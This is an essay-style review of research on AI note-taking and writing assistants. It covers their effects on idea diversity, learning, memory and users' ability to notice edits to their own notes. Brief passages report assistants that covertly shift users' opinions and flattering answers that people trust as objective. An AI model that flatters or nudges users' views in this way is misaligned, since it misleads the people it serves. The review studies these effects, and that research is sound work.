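Early experiments found that AI could help individuals while making a group's work less varied. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarizes two from 2024. Doshi and Hauser found that AI-assisted stories earned higher ratings for creativity but were more like one another. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found that ideas people generated with ChatGPT were more alike than those generated without it.

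Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled six comparisons from four studies, including Doshi and Hauser's, with a total of 1,017 participants. Ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse when people worked with AI, a large effect, though it fell to 0.66 without one outlier. The comparisons were few, and their results varied widely. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so it covers only older models.

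Switching to a different model may not help much. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and report detailed results for 25 of the models, with 50 answers per request from each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

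*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that any two answers to the same request share a subject and format, so they will score high on similarity even if their ideas differ. In Jiang and colleagues' own data, pairs of answers that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the raw scores suggest.

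When asked for a metaphor about time, 43 of the models in the original study mentioned a river in 90.2% of their answers, and 15 newer models did so in 80.5%, so the models converged on ideas as well as wording. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team knows how often people would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that AI had written most of them.

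### What has happened to published writing

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) examined writing outside the laboratory, using about 778,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. After ChatGPT's release, the complexity of the writing varied less within each of the three groups. Rises in AI use predicted later falls in variety for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles.

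Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, which analyzes 14,262 papers presented between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. They argue that the prose did not become more alike, partly because the vocabulary within papers became more varied. But variety within papers is weak evidence about similarity between them. If every author replaced the same plain words with the same rarer ones, each paper could gain variety while the papers grew more alike.

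Kosch and colleagues' measure of shared phrasing is more relevant. From 2009 to 2020, about 0.39% of the distinct four-word phrases in a sample of papers appeared in at least two of them. The share was between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025 and returned to 0.39% in 2026. The rise was small, began before ChatGPT existed, and disappeared when AI use was probably at its highest. The papers' ideas could still have become more alike, which Kosch and colleagues did not measure.

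They also trained software to tell papers published before 2024 from later ones using only words such as "of" and "across". Given one paper from each period, it would pick the later one about 86% of the time. So papers have changed in a common direction, as AI-edited essays did in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues. That alone doesn't make them more alike, because they could still differ from each other as much as before.

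Some convergence began before LLMs. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained models to guess authors' native languages from research abstracts. The better model was right for 72.8% of papers published up to 2015, but only 63.3% of those from 2023 to 2025. Most of the drop came before 2023, as machine translation improved. However, rewriting the abstracts with recent LLMs obscured the authors' native languages more than the changes in writing over that whole period did.

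### Ways to keep ideas varied

AI assistance doesn't always reduce variety. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people refined product ideas with a model that asked them questions, and their refined ideas differed more from one another than their first ideas had.

Terwiesch and colleagues gave GPT-4o a random persona in each session, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. This raised the average distance between ideas from 0.679 to 0.757, close to the students' 0.773. Pooling ideas from four companies' models gave 0.763, which was not significantly different from the students' score. These results are more encouraging than Jiang and colleagues', though the task was much narrower.

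Personas do not reliably make ideas more varied. Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalyzed business ideas from an earlier study, and in all four comparisons, ideas written with random personas were more alike than those written without them. More eccentric personas, such as a Mars colonist, didn't reliably help either.

Having GPT-4o find new solutions to problems the students had chosen seems more relevant to notes, and the average distance in that case was 0.739. But asking it twice in a row to make existing ideas "bolder" reduced the distance to 0.575, partly because it kept adding scents to the products. An assistant that repeatedly "improves" people's notes could have a similar effect if it adds ideas of its own.

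### From shared requests to private notes

Most of these experiments gave everyone the same request and let a model supply some or all of the ideas. An assistant that reorganizes notes starts with different material from each person, so its output should vary more.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested how much human variety survives when AI does the rest. Each story went through planning, writing and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a fresh session of GPT-4 Turbo handled each stage. The average distances between finished stories were:

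| Who did the work | Average distance |
|---|---|
| People at every stage | 0.53 |
| People revised, AI did the rest | 0.40 |
| A person planned, AI did the rest | 0.36 |
| A person wrote the first draft, AI did the rest | 0.28 |
| People reviewed, AI did the rest | 0.21 |
| AI at every stage | 0.19 |

Stories the model wrote from a human plan kept about half of the extra variety that all-human stories had over all-AI ones: (0.36 − 0.19)/(0.53 − 0.19) = 0.5. This condition is the most similar to giving an assistant some notes. Li and colleagues report that the model kept most elements of the plans, and suggest that later rounds reduced variety mainly by making the wording more alike. But the model also had to invent much of each story, which it shouldn't do when reorganizing a diary.

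The polishing experiment in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* is closer still to reorganizing notes. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 2,000 stories and abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT. The variance in writing complexity fell significantly, by 21% to 50% across the datasets and models tested. Of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites, 87% were above 0.95, which suggests that most of the content survived, though a rewrite can score that high and still drop a "maybe". The models are old, but the result makes it likely that rewriting people's notes would make their wording more alike. It is much weaker evidence that their ideas would converge.

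Ideas seem most likely to converge where the assistant adds new material. If a thousand people with LLM wikis ask why they sleep badly and save similar answers, their wikis will share advice that none of them wrote. Summaries could also subtly make people's notes more alike by leaving out the odd, uncertain remarks that set them apart.

A direct test would need real notes from many people on overlapping subjects, since notes on unrelated subjects will differ whatever the assistant does. Researchers would save the originals, then randomly assign some people to have an assistant reorganize their notes, some to do it themselves, and some to leave their notes alone. Within the assisted group, some people would have the same model and others a mixture of models, which would help show whether sharing a model matters.

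The researchers should compare claims as well as embeddings and count the assistant's additions separately. They could also use the ecological method that Schaeffer and colleagues apply to models, which measures variety within each model, between models and across the whole collection. Applied to people's notes, it would distinguish notes that became repetitive from notes that became more like everyone else's.

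Even then, the test would show only how the notes changed. To find out whether the people themselves came to think more alike, the researchers would have to ask them for their views later, without letting them look at their notes.

### When convergence does harm

Much convergence is harmless. One of Utami and Sasano's models was far less accurate at identifying British authors in recent papers, and mostly classified them as American. Few readers will mind if "colour" becomes "color", and clearer sentences or familiar headings make notes easier to use.

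Wording can still show how a writer is feeling. The Sourati team that studied polishing warns that more uniform writing could make signs of depression harder to detect. Someone rereading their diary to see how they were coping might also miss such signs if every entry sounded equally calm.

Convergence of ideas can cost a group more, because people who make different mistakes can correct one another. Suppose three colleagues are deciding whether a supplier is reliable, and each gets such questions wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong or all three are:

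3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If three people are each wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about 10% of the time. If all three instead adopt the conclusion of the same AI summary, and it is also wrong 20% of the time, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time. The real loss of accuracy would usually be smaller, since people who read the same documents tend to share some mistakes anyway.

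The review by Sourati and colleagues also cites a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In their mathematical model, a varied group of problem solvers can do better than a group of the best individuals, because people who search in different ways get stuck in different places. The result depends on assumptions about the problem and the people, so it doesn't prove that more variety always helps.

Variety can also bring worse ideas. In Terwiesch and colleagues' study, the further a student's idea was from the nearest AI idea, the less people wanted to buy the product it described. That matters less when a group can discard its bad ideas and keep the best one than when everyone has to follow the same safety procedure.

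The three colleagues could still use a shared summary to find documents and check facts. To keep their disagreements useful, each could write down a judgment and the reasons for it before reading the summary, and they could keep those notes separate until they have discussed them.

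## What people learn and remember when AI organizes for them

An assistant could reorganize someone's notes without error and still leave that person knowing less than if they had done the work themselves. Deciding where the coffee remark belonged, for example, might have fixed it in their memory. To check this, researchers have to test people as well as notes. So far they have mostly tested students on new lectures and texts, and nobody appears to have run such a trial on people's own old notes.

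### What offloading costs and frees

Cognitive offloading means using an action or an outside aid to reduce the mental work of a task. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from a 2016 paper by Risko and Gilbert, and its examples include counting on one's fingers, setting a reminder and writing a note. Keeping notes was therefore a form of offloading long before AI. Paper notes reduced how much people had to remember, but people still had to choose, order and compare what they had written, which an AI assistant can also do for them.

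In the experiments in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, offloading improved people's performance on the immediate task but weakened their later memory of what they had offloaded. Telling people in advance about a memory test made up for at least some of the loss. Unlike students, who often know that a test is coming, people who keep diaries get no such warning.

Saving information can also help people remember other things. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone reported three experiments on this in *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015). According to Scientific American, volunteers studied a file containing eight words, either saved or just closed it, and then studied a second list. Those who had saved the first file remembered more of the second list. Saving made no difference when the first file held only two words, too few to interfere with the new ones, or when people had reason to think the file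 might not be saved properly.

An assistant that rewrites what it stores could fail that last condition. People who doubt that their original wording will survive may keep rehearsing it, and so gain nothing from having saved it. If they trust the assistant too much, they may get the benefit of saving it but lose the wording.

In *The saving enhanced memory effect can be observed when only a subset*, Fellers and Storm (2024) found the effect even when people saved only some of the items. A review, *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, cites evidence that saving a list can also improve performance on an unrelated task. But *Consequences of cognitive offloading* concludes that the mental capacity this frees helps people form memories only when they are trying to learn something. An assistant that files this week's reading notes might therefore help a student learn the next chapter, but not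 improve the memory of someone who watches television instead.

Most of this research used short lists of words, which have little in common with a diary. Some of it is still relevant to linking notes, because it tested whether people who offload a list still think about how its items relate. Earlier work suggested that they might, at least when all the words shared a theme. *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* used lists of 20 unrelated words and found that people who offloaded them processed both the words and the relations between them less. Notes on sleep share a theme, but a note on sleep and a note on bread do not, and a similarity search would probably miss the link between them as well.

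### Why making the structure can help

People tend to remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. Someone who sees "hot" and "c___" and has to think of "cold" is more likely to remember the word than someone who sees both words in full. Organizing notes involves much more than supplying a missing word, because the person has to recall what each note was about, decide which ones matter and find a heading that covers them.

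How much people learn from taking their own notes depends a lot on how they take them. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (Joshi and Vogel, 2026) cites experiments by Bretzing and Kulhavy in which students who copied text word for word did worse on a test than those who paraphrased or summarized it. Copying takes effort, but a person can do it without thinking much about the meaning.

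A ready-made structure can help too. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, Klopukh (2026) describes a 2023 meta-analysis by Ponce and colleagues on outlines, which are probably the closest classroom equivalent of an assistant's summary page. College students learned more when they outlined a text than when they only reviewed it, but they also learned more when an instructor gave them an outline. So the generation effect alone can't show that people should organize everything by hand, because whether they should depends on how much of the work the help takes away.

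### Three amounts of help in a lecture

Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, varied exactly that. They recruited 30 students at the University of Michigan who said they had trouble taking notes. Each student watched three lectures of about nine minutes on LLMs, with no way to pause or replay them, and typed notes in an editor beside a panel of AI-made text. They could drag anything from the panel into their notes. The panel showed something different for each lecture:

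- **Automated notes:** a structured block, with headings and bullet points, every one to two minutes.
- **Short summaries:** a sentence or so about every 15 seconds.
- **Transcript:** the lecturer's words, divided into short blocks.

GPT-4o prepared the notes and summaries in advance, and the researchers checked them against the lectures, so errors in them are unlikely to explain the results. After each lecture the students had one minute to tidy their notes. They then took a closed-book test with two multiple-choice and three open questions, and afterward revised their answers with their notes open.

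| Average per student | Automated notes | Short summaries | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book score | 10.28 | 13.88 | about 11.85 |
| Score after consulting notes | 12.12 | 15.29 | about 13.29 |
| Words in the finished notes | 301 | 170 | 144 |
| Words typed by hand | 94 | 87 | 110 |
| Share of inserted AI units edited | 8% | 40% | 26% |

The short summaries led to significantly higher scores than either alternative on both tests. On the closed-book test, their lead over the automated notes was 3.6 points, more than one standard deviation. The transcript's lead over the automated notes is less certain. It was just significant in one analysis of the closed-book test, but the follow-up comparisons that Chen and colleagues report confirm only the summaries' advantage.

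The students who learned least did not type significantly less than the others. They differed more in how they used the AI's text. With short summaries, students inserted about eight units and edited 40% of them. With automated notes, they inserted slightly more but edited only 8%. One student admitted to "zoning out" with the automated notes, and another expected them to help but couldn't remember where anything was.

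Chen and colleagues were surprised that students with automated notes still scored lower when they could consult their notes. They suggest that a structure someone else has made is harder to interpret. But consulting the notes raised scores by 1.8 points with automated notes and by 1.4 with each of the other types, which suggests that the main loss came earlier, during the lecture. The larger gain doesn't show that automated notes were better to consult, because students who start lower have more room to improve.

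The cause of that loss is less clear. The automated notes were more structured than the summaries, but they also arrived later, when the lecturer had often moved on. Testing structured notes every 15 seconds, or plain summaries every two minutes, would help separate the two explanations. Ten students also ignored the automated notes and wrote everything by hand, while eight used nothing else, and the averages can't show which students did worst.

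The study also had no condition without AI, because the researchers reasoned that students could always ignore the panel. But a panel full of text can still distract people, so the study can't show whether the summaries work better than ordinary note-taking. The lectures were short, the tests came within minutes, and the researchers didn't assess the quality of the notes. Students said they preferred the automated version, although the transcript was the only alternative they rated significantly worse.

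### Three days later

A 2024 school experiment in England did include ordinary notes, and its test came after a longer delay. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues analyzed results from 344 pupils aged 14 and 15. Each pupil studied two passages of about 385 words, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. For one passage, every pupil used only a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. For the other, one group took notes without the chatbot, and a second group took notes and used the chatbot. The researchers did not tell the pupils there would be a test, which makes the study a little more like private note-taking than most.

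Three days later, without the passages, the pupils scored:

| Measure | Chatbot alone, then notes alone (first group) | Chatbot alone, then both (second group) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the text, out of 20 | 8.83 and 10.80 | 8.95 and 9.68 |
| Comprehension, out of 12 | 4.00 and 4.89 | 3.80 and 4.11 |
| Free recall, out of 50 | 4.32 and 5.36 | 4.32 and 4.20 |

(The headings give the order of the scores. The pupils used the two methods in random order.)

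Taking notes alone led to better results than using the chatbot alone on all three measures. Adding notes to chatbot use helped much less, and not at all on free recall. No participant both took notes alone and took notes with the chatbot, so Kreijkes and colleagues could compare those two methods only indirectly, by checking which had the larger advantage over the chatbot alone. The advantage was larger for notes alone, by 1.35 points on facts and 0.59 on comprehension.

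Copying is a plausible explanation for the results. Among pupils who had both tools, about a quarter wrote notes in which more than 70% of the three-word sequences also appeared in the chatbot's answers, and 16% wrote notes with more than 90% overlap. This group's notes were about as long as those of pupils working alone. Time spent on the task doesn't seem to explain the results, because it did not predict scores.

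Without a group that only read the passages, the experiment can't show whether the chatbot harmed learning or just helped less than notes did. The test may also have missed some of what pupils learned from the chatbot. Many asked it about things outside the passages, such as Nelson Mandela's life story or why America was afraid of communism, and the test didn't cover the answers.

### Experiments that found no clear loss

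Joshi and Vogel did not find that people understood a text better when they did more of the work themselves, though they had expected to. They tested margin notes that an AI model helps write beside a passage the reader has selected. Paid participants read documents of about 500 words online, made three notes on each, and answered six multiple-choice questions about each document two hours later.

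Joshi and Vogel had 30 people either select passages for an AI to summarize or press a button that made it choose the passages as well. In a second experiment, 32 people tried six ways of making a note, from receiving an AI summary to writing everything themselves. Comprehension did not differ significantly in either experiment. In the second, the median score was four out of six with AI summaries and five with every other method, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). Joshi and Vogel also found no significant differences in later versions with a 24-hour delay, and with harder documents and a finer scoring scale.

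People can apparently learn about as much from a note even when they feel it is hardly theirs. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median rating of how much the result felt like their own was about 24 with AI summaries and 100 when they wrote without AI. Even choosing the passages made a difference, with a median of about 50 compared with 7 when the AI chose them.

Experiments with about 30 people can easily miss a modest effect, and the result that came closest to showing one was unfavorable to AI summaries. But the difference from the lecture study may also come from the task. A student who stops paying attention to a lecture misses part of it, while Joshi and Vogel's readers had no time limit and could reread the document whenever they liked. If people learn mostly by reading carefully, it may not matter much whether they or an AI write the margin comments.

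Klopukh's thesis gives some support to that idea. In its experiment, 273 college students read six passages of about 900 words. They then spent five minutes on each passage, either rereading it or reviewing it beside a study guide written by ChatGPT. Some of the guides had 20 blanks to fill in from lists of possible answers. Neither kind of guide improved test scores overall. The data were about 11 times as likely if the fill-in guides and rereading worked equally well as if they differed. For the plain guides, the ratio was about six. This is better evidence of no difference than a nonsignificant test result would be.

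Students with the fill-in guides did better than students with the plain ones on questions whose answers had appeared in a blank, but their lead over students who reread was too uncertain to be strong evidence. Students with the fill-in guides were also less overconfident about how well they would do. An exercise that takes a few seconds may help people remember a particular fact without improving their grasp of the whole text. Klopukh notes that recall practice often has this limit.

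*Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* used a longer delay, testing students 14 days after they had written essays with or without an LLM. All 50 students wrote a new essay without AI. Those who had used an LLM earlier averaged 6.50, and the others averaged 6.23. Because the sample was small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a 1.6-point advantage for the AI group to a 1.1-point disadvantage. The new essay also tested how well students could write, not how well they remembered what they had written about.

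Some reviews are much more positive about AI. Klopukh cites Wang and Fan's 2025 meta-analysis of 51 studies, which found that ChatGPT had a strong benefit for learning. But some of those studies had only nine people in each group, and many had little control over how students used the model. Kreijkes and colleagues cite another review, by Deng and colleagues, and point out that several of its studies let students use an LLM during the assessment. Because those students had a model's help, their scores don't measure what they would know on their own.

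### Replacing the work or supplying material for it

The best explanation for these mixed results may be that some help replaces the work of selecting and structuring, while other help supplies material for it. Adhikari (2026), in *Doom Researching*, draws a similar line between substitutive and assistive offloading. The paper is about people who keep asking AI for explanations without producing anything, and it offers a simple model of what a person knows after each exchange:

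new knowledge = old knowledge + synthesis + recall and explanation − substitutive offloading

Adhikari has no data for estimating the weights on the last three terms. The minus sign on the last term implies that handing work to a model destroys knowledge a person already has, but the experiments suggest at most that people learn less when they skip the work. Without that term, the equation would still show no gain for someone who did no synthesis or recall.

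In the lecture study, students who got short summaries had less to type but still had to decide which points to keep and how to arrange them. Students who got automated notes had few of those decisions left to make. The school results are consistent with this pattern, since pupils who pasted in the chatbot's answers had the material but skipped much of the work. But the students and pupils chose how much to edit or copy, and those who copied most may have been less interested from the start.

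For the notes on sleep, the first kind of help would be a finished page called "Why I sleep badly". The second would be the three notes side by side, dated and in order, with the article Ana sent underneath. Both save the person a search, but only the second leaves them to notice that they skipped the coffee on the same night that the run didn't hurt their sleep.

The line is not always clear. Choosing which notes to show is also selection, and if the assistant leaves out the second note, the person can't notice the coffee. A finished page can also become raw material if its reader takes it apart. The fill-in guides had a ready-made structure but still gave students something to do.

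### New lectures and old ideas

All of these trials gave people information that was new to them, or at least new in that form. With personal notes, the person has already had the thought and did some of the encoding when writing it down. An assistant that later files "Late run, slept fine" under Health can't undo that encoding.

Some notes are still much like a lecture. A saved article the person has never read is new material, and if they read only the assistant's summary, most of what they learn will come from it. Reading notes fall somewhere between unread material and the person's own thoughts. Even a person's own thoughts can become unfamiliar after six years, and sorting them might be the only time the person would try to remember what they meant.

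Connections between familiar notes may still be new to the person who wrote them. The person knows that they slept badly, baked a good loaf and might take a job with an early start, but they may never have considered these things together. The lecture results seem most likely to apply to these connections, because students given automated notes lost the chance to work out a structure themselves. But someone who already knows the material can judge a suggested connection quickly, and might learn more from it than a student new to the subject.

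The effect also depends on what the person would have done without the assistant. The experiments compared AI help with another way of studying, but many people would have left their old notes alone. For them, an assistant's page doesn't replace any practice, and reading it could remind them of a thought they had forgotten. Someone who regularly rereads and sorts old notes, as Karpathy did with his single long note, could lose that practice if an assistant did the work.

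## Whether people notice changes to their own ideas

Even when an assistant shows its edits, keeps the originals and asks for approval, the note-taker still has to spot a bad change. Someone who reads "Late runs do not affect my sleep" in their own notebook may take it for their own earlier conclusion unless they realize that they never wrote anything so definite.

### How people judge where a sentence came from

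*Source monitoring* is psychologists' term for working out where a memory came from. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) explains that people look for details in the memory, such as the time and place, what they felt, and the mental effort they made. Someone who remembers lying awake and typing "Late run?" will conclude that the words are theirs. When such details are missing, people rely on how familiar a sentence seems or how easily it reads.

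An edit to a person's notes is hard to notice because the edited note seems familiar, reads easily and sits in their own notebook. If the assistant made the change overnight, the person has no memory of it either. Style can reveal an edit, but not reliably. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, randomly split 69 readers with a background in machine learning into two groups and told only one group whether a person or a small Llama model had written or edited each research abstract. The other group had to guess and could not do so reliably, though they were confident in their answers. The readers had not written the abstracts themselves, and people might recognize changes to their own style more easily.

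Zindulka and colleagues tested memory for people's own work. They had 184 people suggest solutions to problems such as plastic in the oceans, then write a sentence about each idea. For each step, people either worked alone or took text from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 mini. About a week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with unfamiliar ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea and the wording had come from them alone or with AI. The estimated results were:

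| Source of the idea and the sentence | Idea's source correct | Sentence's source correct | Confidence about the idea's source (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, then person | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| AI, then person | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Person, then AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| AI, then AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

When people had put a chatbot's idea into their own words, they later claimed the idea as their own about 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were nearly as confident as when they had done everything themselves. People also overestimated their overall accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

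The third row is the closest match to a note that an assistant has reworded. In that row, people usually recognized the AI's wording, but in 36% of cases they also credited the AI with an idea that was theirs. Someone reading a polished note about coffee might therefore dismiss their own suspicion as something the assistant made up.

People might more easily remember where the ideas in their private notes came from, because an experience like a bad night is more memorable than one of many ideas listed in an online study. But a week is a short time compared with the age of many notes.

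### Ownership and control

People often sign text that doesn't feel like theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), 30 people made four postcards from New York. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words in one written by GPT-3, chose one from three AI versions, and accepted one AI version unchanged. They felt less ownership of each AI postcard than of the one they had written. But when they published the postcards on a website and filled in the author's name, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI for each type of AI postcard.

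Editing a postcard made people feel more in control than choosing or accepting one, but did not significantly increase their sense of ownership. In Joshi and Vogel's experiment, by contrast, people felt more ownership of an AI-written margin note if they had chosen the passage. Both samples were small, so it is unclear how much a little involvement increases the sense of ownership.

Whether a rewrite sounds like the person who wrote the notes doesn't show whether it is accurate. It can preserve every doubt in the original even if it sounds like someone else. It can also reverse a claim while sounding exactly like the person, so an assistant that imitates their style well might make its errors harder to find.

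### Suggestions that move opinions

AI suggestions can also change what people think while they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch's team had 1,506 Americans write short posts about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favored social media, some had one that opposed it, and the rest had none. People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as people writing alone. In a survey afterward, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

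Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Of those who already agreed with it, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in favor of standardized testing as people wrote essays. Their views ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggested position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote without AI. The views of the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions also shifted. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

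In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance and used GPT-4 on four topics, including fracking and the death penalty. Opinions again moved toward the model's side. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them afterward did not reduce the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

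For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) replayed AI-assisted writing sessions to 19 people who had just finished them, and analyzed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions typically appeared after a two-second pause, often before writers had worked out what to say, so writers spent much of their effort judging the model's ideas and building on them. Topics the model suggested were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control because they could always edit.

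The three papers share authors, the researchers deliberately slanted the assistants, and Williams-Ceci's team measured only short-term effects. The results apply poorly to an assistant that tidies a finished note. They are more relevant when someone is still making up their mind, for example about the job with the 6:30 start, and asks a wiki for advice as they write.

Mor Naaman, who worked on the later experiments, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea began with him. Rough notes likewise help people know which ideas began with them, as long as nothing overwrites the notes.

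### When researchers secretly change people's answers

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the shift may happen because people infer their attitudes from what they have written. If so, an altered note could mislead its writer about their own views. Psychologists have come close to testing this in experiments on *choice blindness*, in which they secretly change a person's answer and see whether the person notices.

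*Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory* (Cochran, 2015) describes a 2012 study by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg in which people rated their agreement with moral and political statements on a clipboard. A hidden sticky pad then reversed some of the statements, so that a person who wanted to forbid government surveillance of email now seemed to support it. When asked to explain their answers, participants noticed fewer than half of the reversals. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original position.

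The effects can last. In a 2011 study that Cochran also describes, people rated 90 psychological symptoms on a five-point scale, and the researchers then changed two of each person's ratings by two points. Most people (63%) accepted both changes. A week later, they reported more trouble with those two symptoms than with symptoms whose ratings were unchanged. People who had noticed the changes showed no such difference.

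In Cochran's own experiment, which tested memory, 180 students watched a slideshow of a theft, answered ten questions about it, and later saw a set of answers with three of the ten altered. Their memories shifted toward the altered answers, but less when they believed the answers were their own than when they thought another student had given them. Cochran had expected this, because only people who think they are reading their own answers have a reason to object that they never gave that answer.

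These experiments changed ratings and survey statements, which people may remember less well than sentences they composed. But reversing someone's stated political views is a much bigger change than dropping "I think", and many people missed the reversal. The symptom study suggests that noticing a change protects people from its effects, although people who notice may differ in other ways.

### Why satisfaction is weak evidence

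If people don't notice that an assistant has removed a "maybe" from their note, they can't complain about it. They can see that the note is clearer and took no effort, so they may rate the assistant highly. As described earlier, Abdulhai and colleagues found that heavy AI users were about as satisfied as other writers despite losing some of their voice, and Chen and colleagues found that students preferred the automated notes they learned least from.

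People can also mistake agreement for quality. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes experiments in which participants trusted flattering AI answers more and often called them "objective", even when the models only repeated the participants' own views.

Still, people's preferences matter. Someone who knows that a summary leaves things out may reasonably accept the omissions to save an hour, and is the best judge of what that hour is worth. Convenience doesn't explain every preference. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study had already finished their own paragraphs, so choosing the AI version saved them no work.

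A person's preference can only take account of losses they know about. If someone is glad they didn't have to sort their notes, that is good evidence that the assistant saved them a chore, but they could be wrong in believing that the notes still match what they thought.

### Approval as a safeguard

Asking people to approve edits should help, but Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that many people approve with little revision. The researchers asked writers to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but writers changed it only 23% of the time, and most changes were minor. The approved paragraphs made the writers seem more extreme, which most had said they didn't want.

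In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some saw a warning such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme." The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI version or preferred it. Röttger and colleagues infer that ignorance is probably not why people accept these changes. But a general warning doesn't show which sentence has changed, so a writer could believe the warning and still miss the change. The researchers also note that people might check more carefully when more is at stake.

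An editing rate doesn't show how many errors people catch. To measure that, researchers would have to plant known errors in AI edits to people's notes, and nobody seems to have done so. Nor does there seem to be a measurement of how quickly attention falls as a list of edits grows. Long lists would be a problem even if it never fell. Suppose a careful reader catches each bad edit 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of catching all of them is:

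- one bad edit: 0.90
- ten bad edits: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35
- 20 bad edits: 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

If tiredness lowered the catch rate to 70%, the chance of catching all ten would be about 3%.

When an app edits notes silently, people can only check the changes against their memory, and the choice-blindness results suggest that memory is a poor check. A marked list of changes shows the old wording beside the new, so a person can see that "I think" was removed without having to remember writing it. But the edits have already taken effect, and they stay if the person never opens the list.

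An app can also keep suggestions outside the notes until the person accepts them. Someone who ignores the suggestions keeps their original note, which may be rough but has no errors added by the app. This seems the safest of the three designs for the notes, although no experiment appears to have compared the designs on people's own notes. But suggestions pile up, and someone who clears 200 of them with an "accept all" button has checked little more than someone whose assistant edits silently. Gwern's proposal to approve edits in batches carries the same risk if the batches are large.

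Rejected suggestions may still have an effect. In Williams-Ceci's first experiment, people's opinions shifted even if they accepted none of the model's words. Someone who rejects the suggestion "coffee appears to be causing my poor sleep" keeps the original doubt in their notebook, but they have still read the firmer claim.

### Notes from months or years ago

People reviewing an edit to a note they wrote yesterday can usually remember what they meant, but they may not remember with older notes. The evidence on this comes from small studies that did not involve AI.

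Merckelbach, Wessel and Horselenberg (1997), in *The Accuracy of Autobiographical Memory*, had ten people record daily events for a week. In a surprise test four months later, the participants often mistook entries they had never written for their own memories. The two diarists in Conway, Collins and colleagues' *Recollections of true and false autobiographical memories* (1996) did better. They recorded true and false events and thoughts for five months, and seven months later they still recognized the true ones at high rates. They tended to recollect the events, while the thoughts mostly just felt familiar. This is a concern for private notes, which often record thoughts, because a slightly altered thought could feel familiar too.

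The closest test comes from *Recognition accuracy for original and altered verbal memory reports in older adults* (2009). A year after 33 people described events from their lives, they read original and altered versions of their accounts and judged which were authentic. They did well when the event was recent or emotional, or when the change affected a central part of the story. They made more mistakes when the event was long ago and the change was a plausible one to a minor detail. Many AI edits also look plausible and minor, such as changing "slept ok" to "slept well", but that edit could affect what the person concludes about coffee.

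Nobody appears to have given people AI-edited versions of notes they wrote months earlier and measured how many distortions they recognize. It is also unknown whether regular users learn to spot the kinds of changes their assistant tends to make, or whether rereading an altered note over several years gradually replaces the original memory. Omissions could be especially hard to catch because, if the assistant drops a mention of coffee from a note on sleep, for example, every remaining sentence may look right.

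## Whether a notebook can be part of a mind

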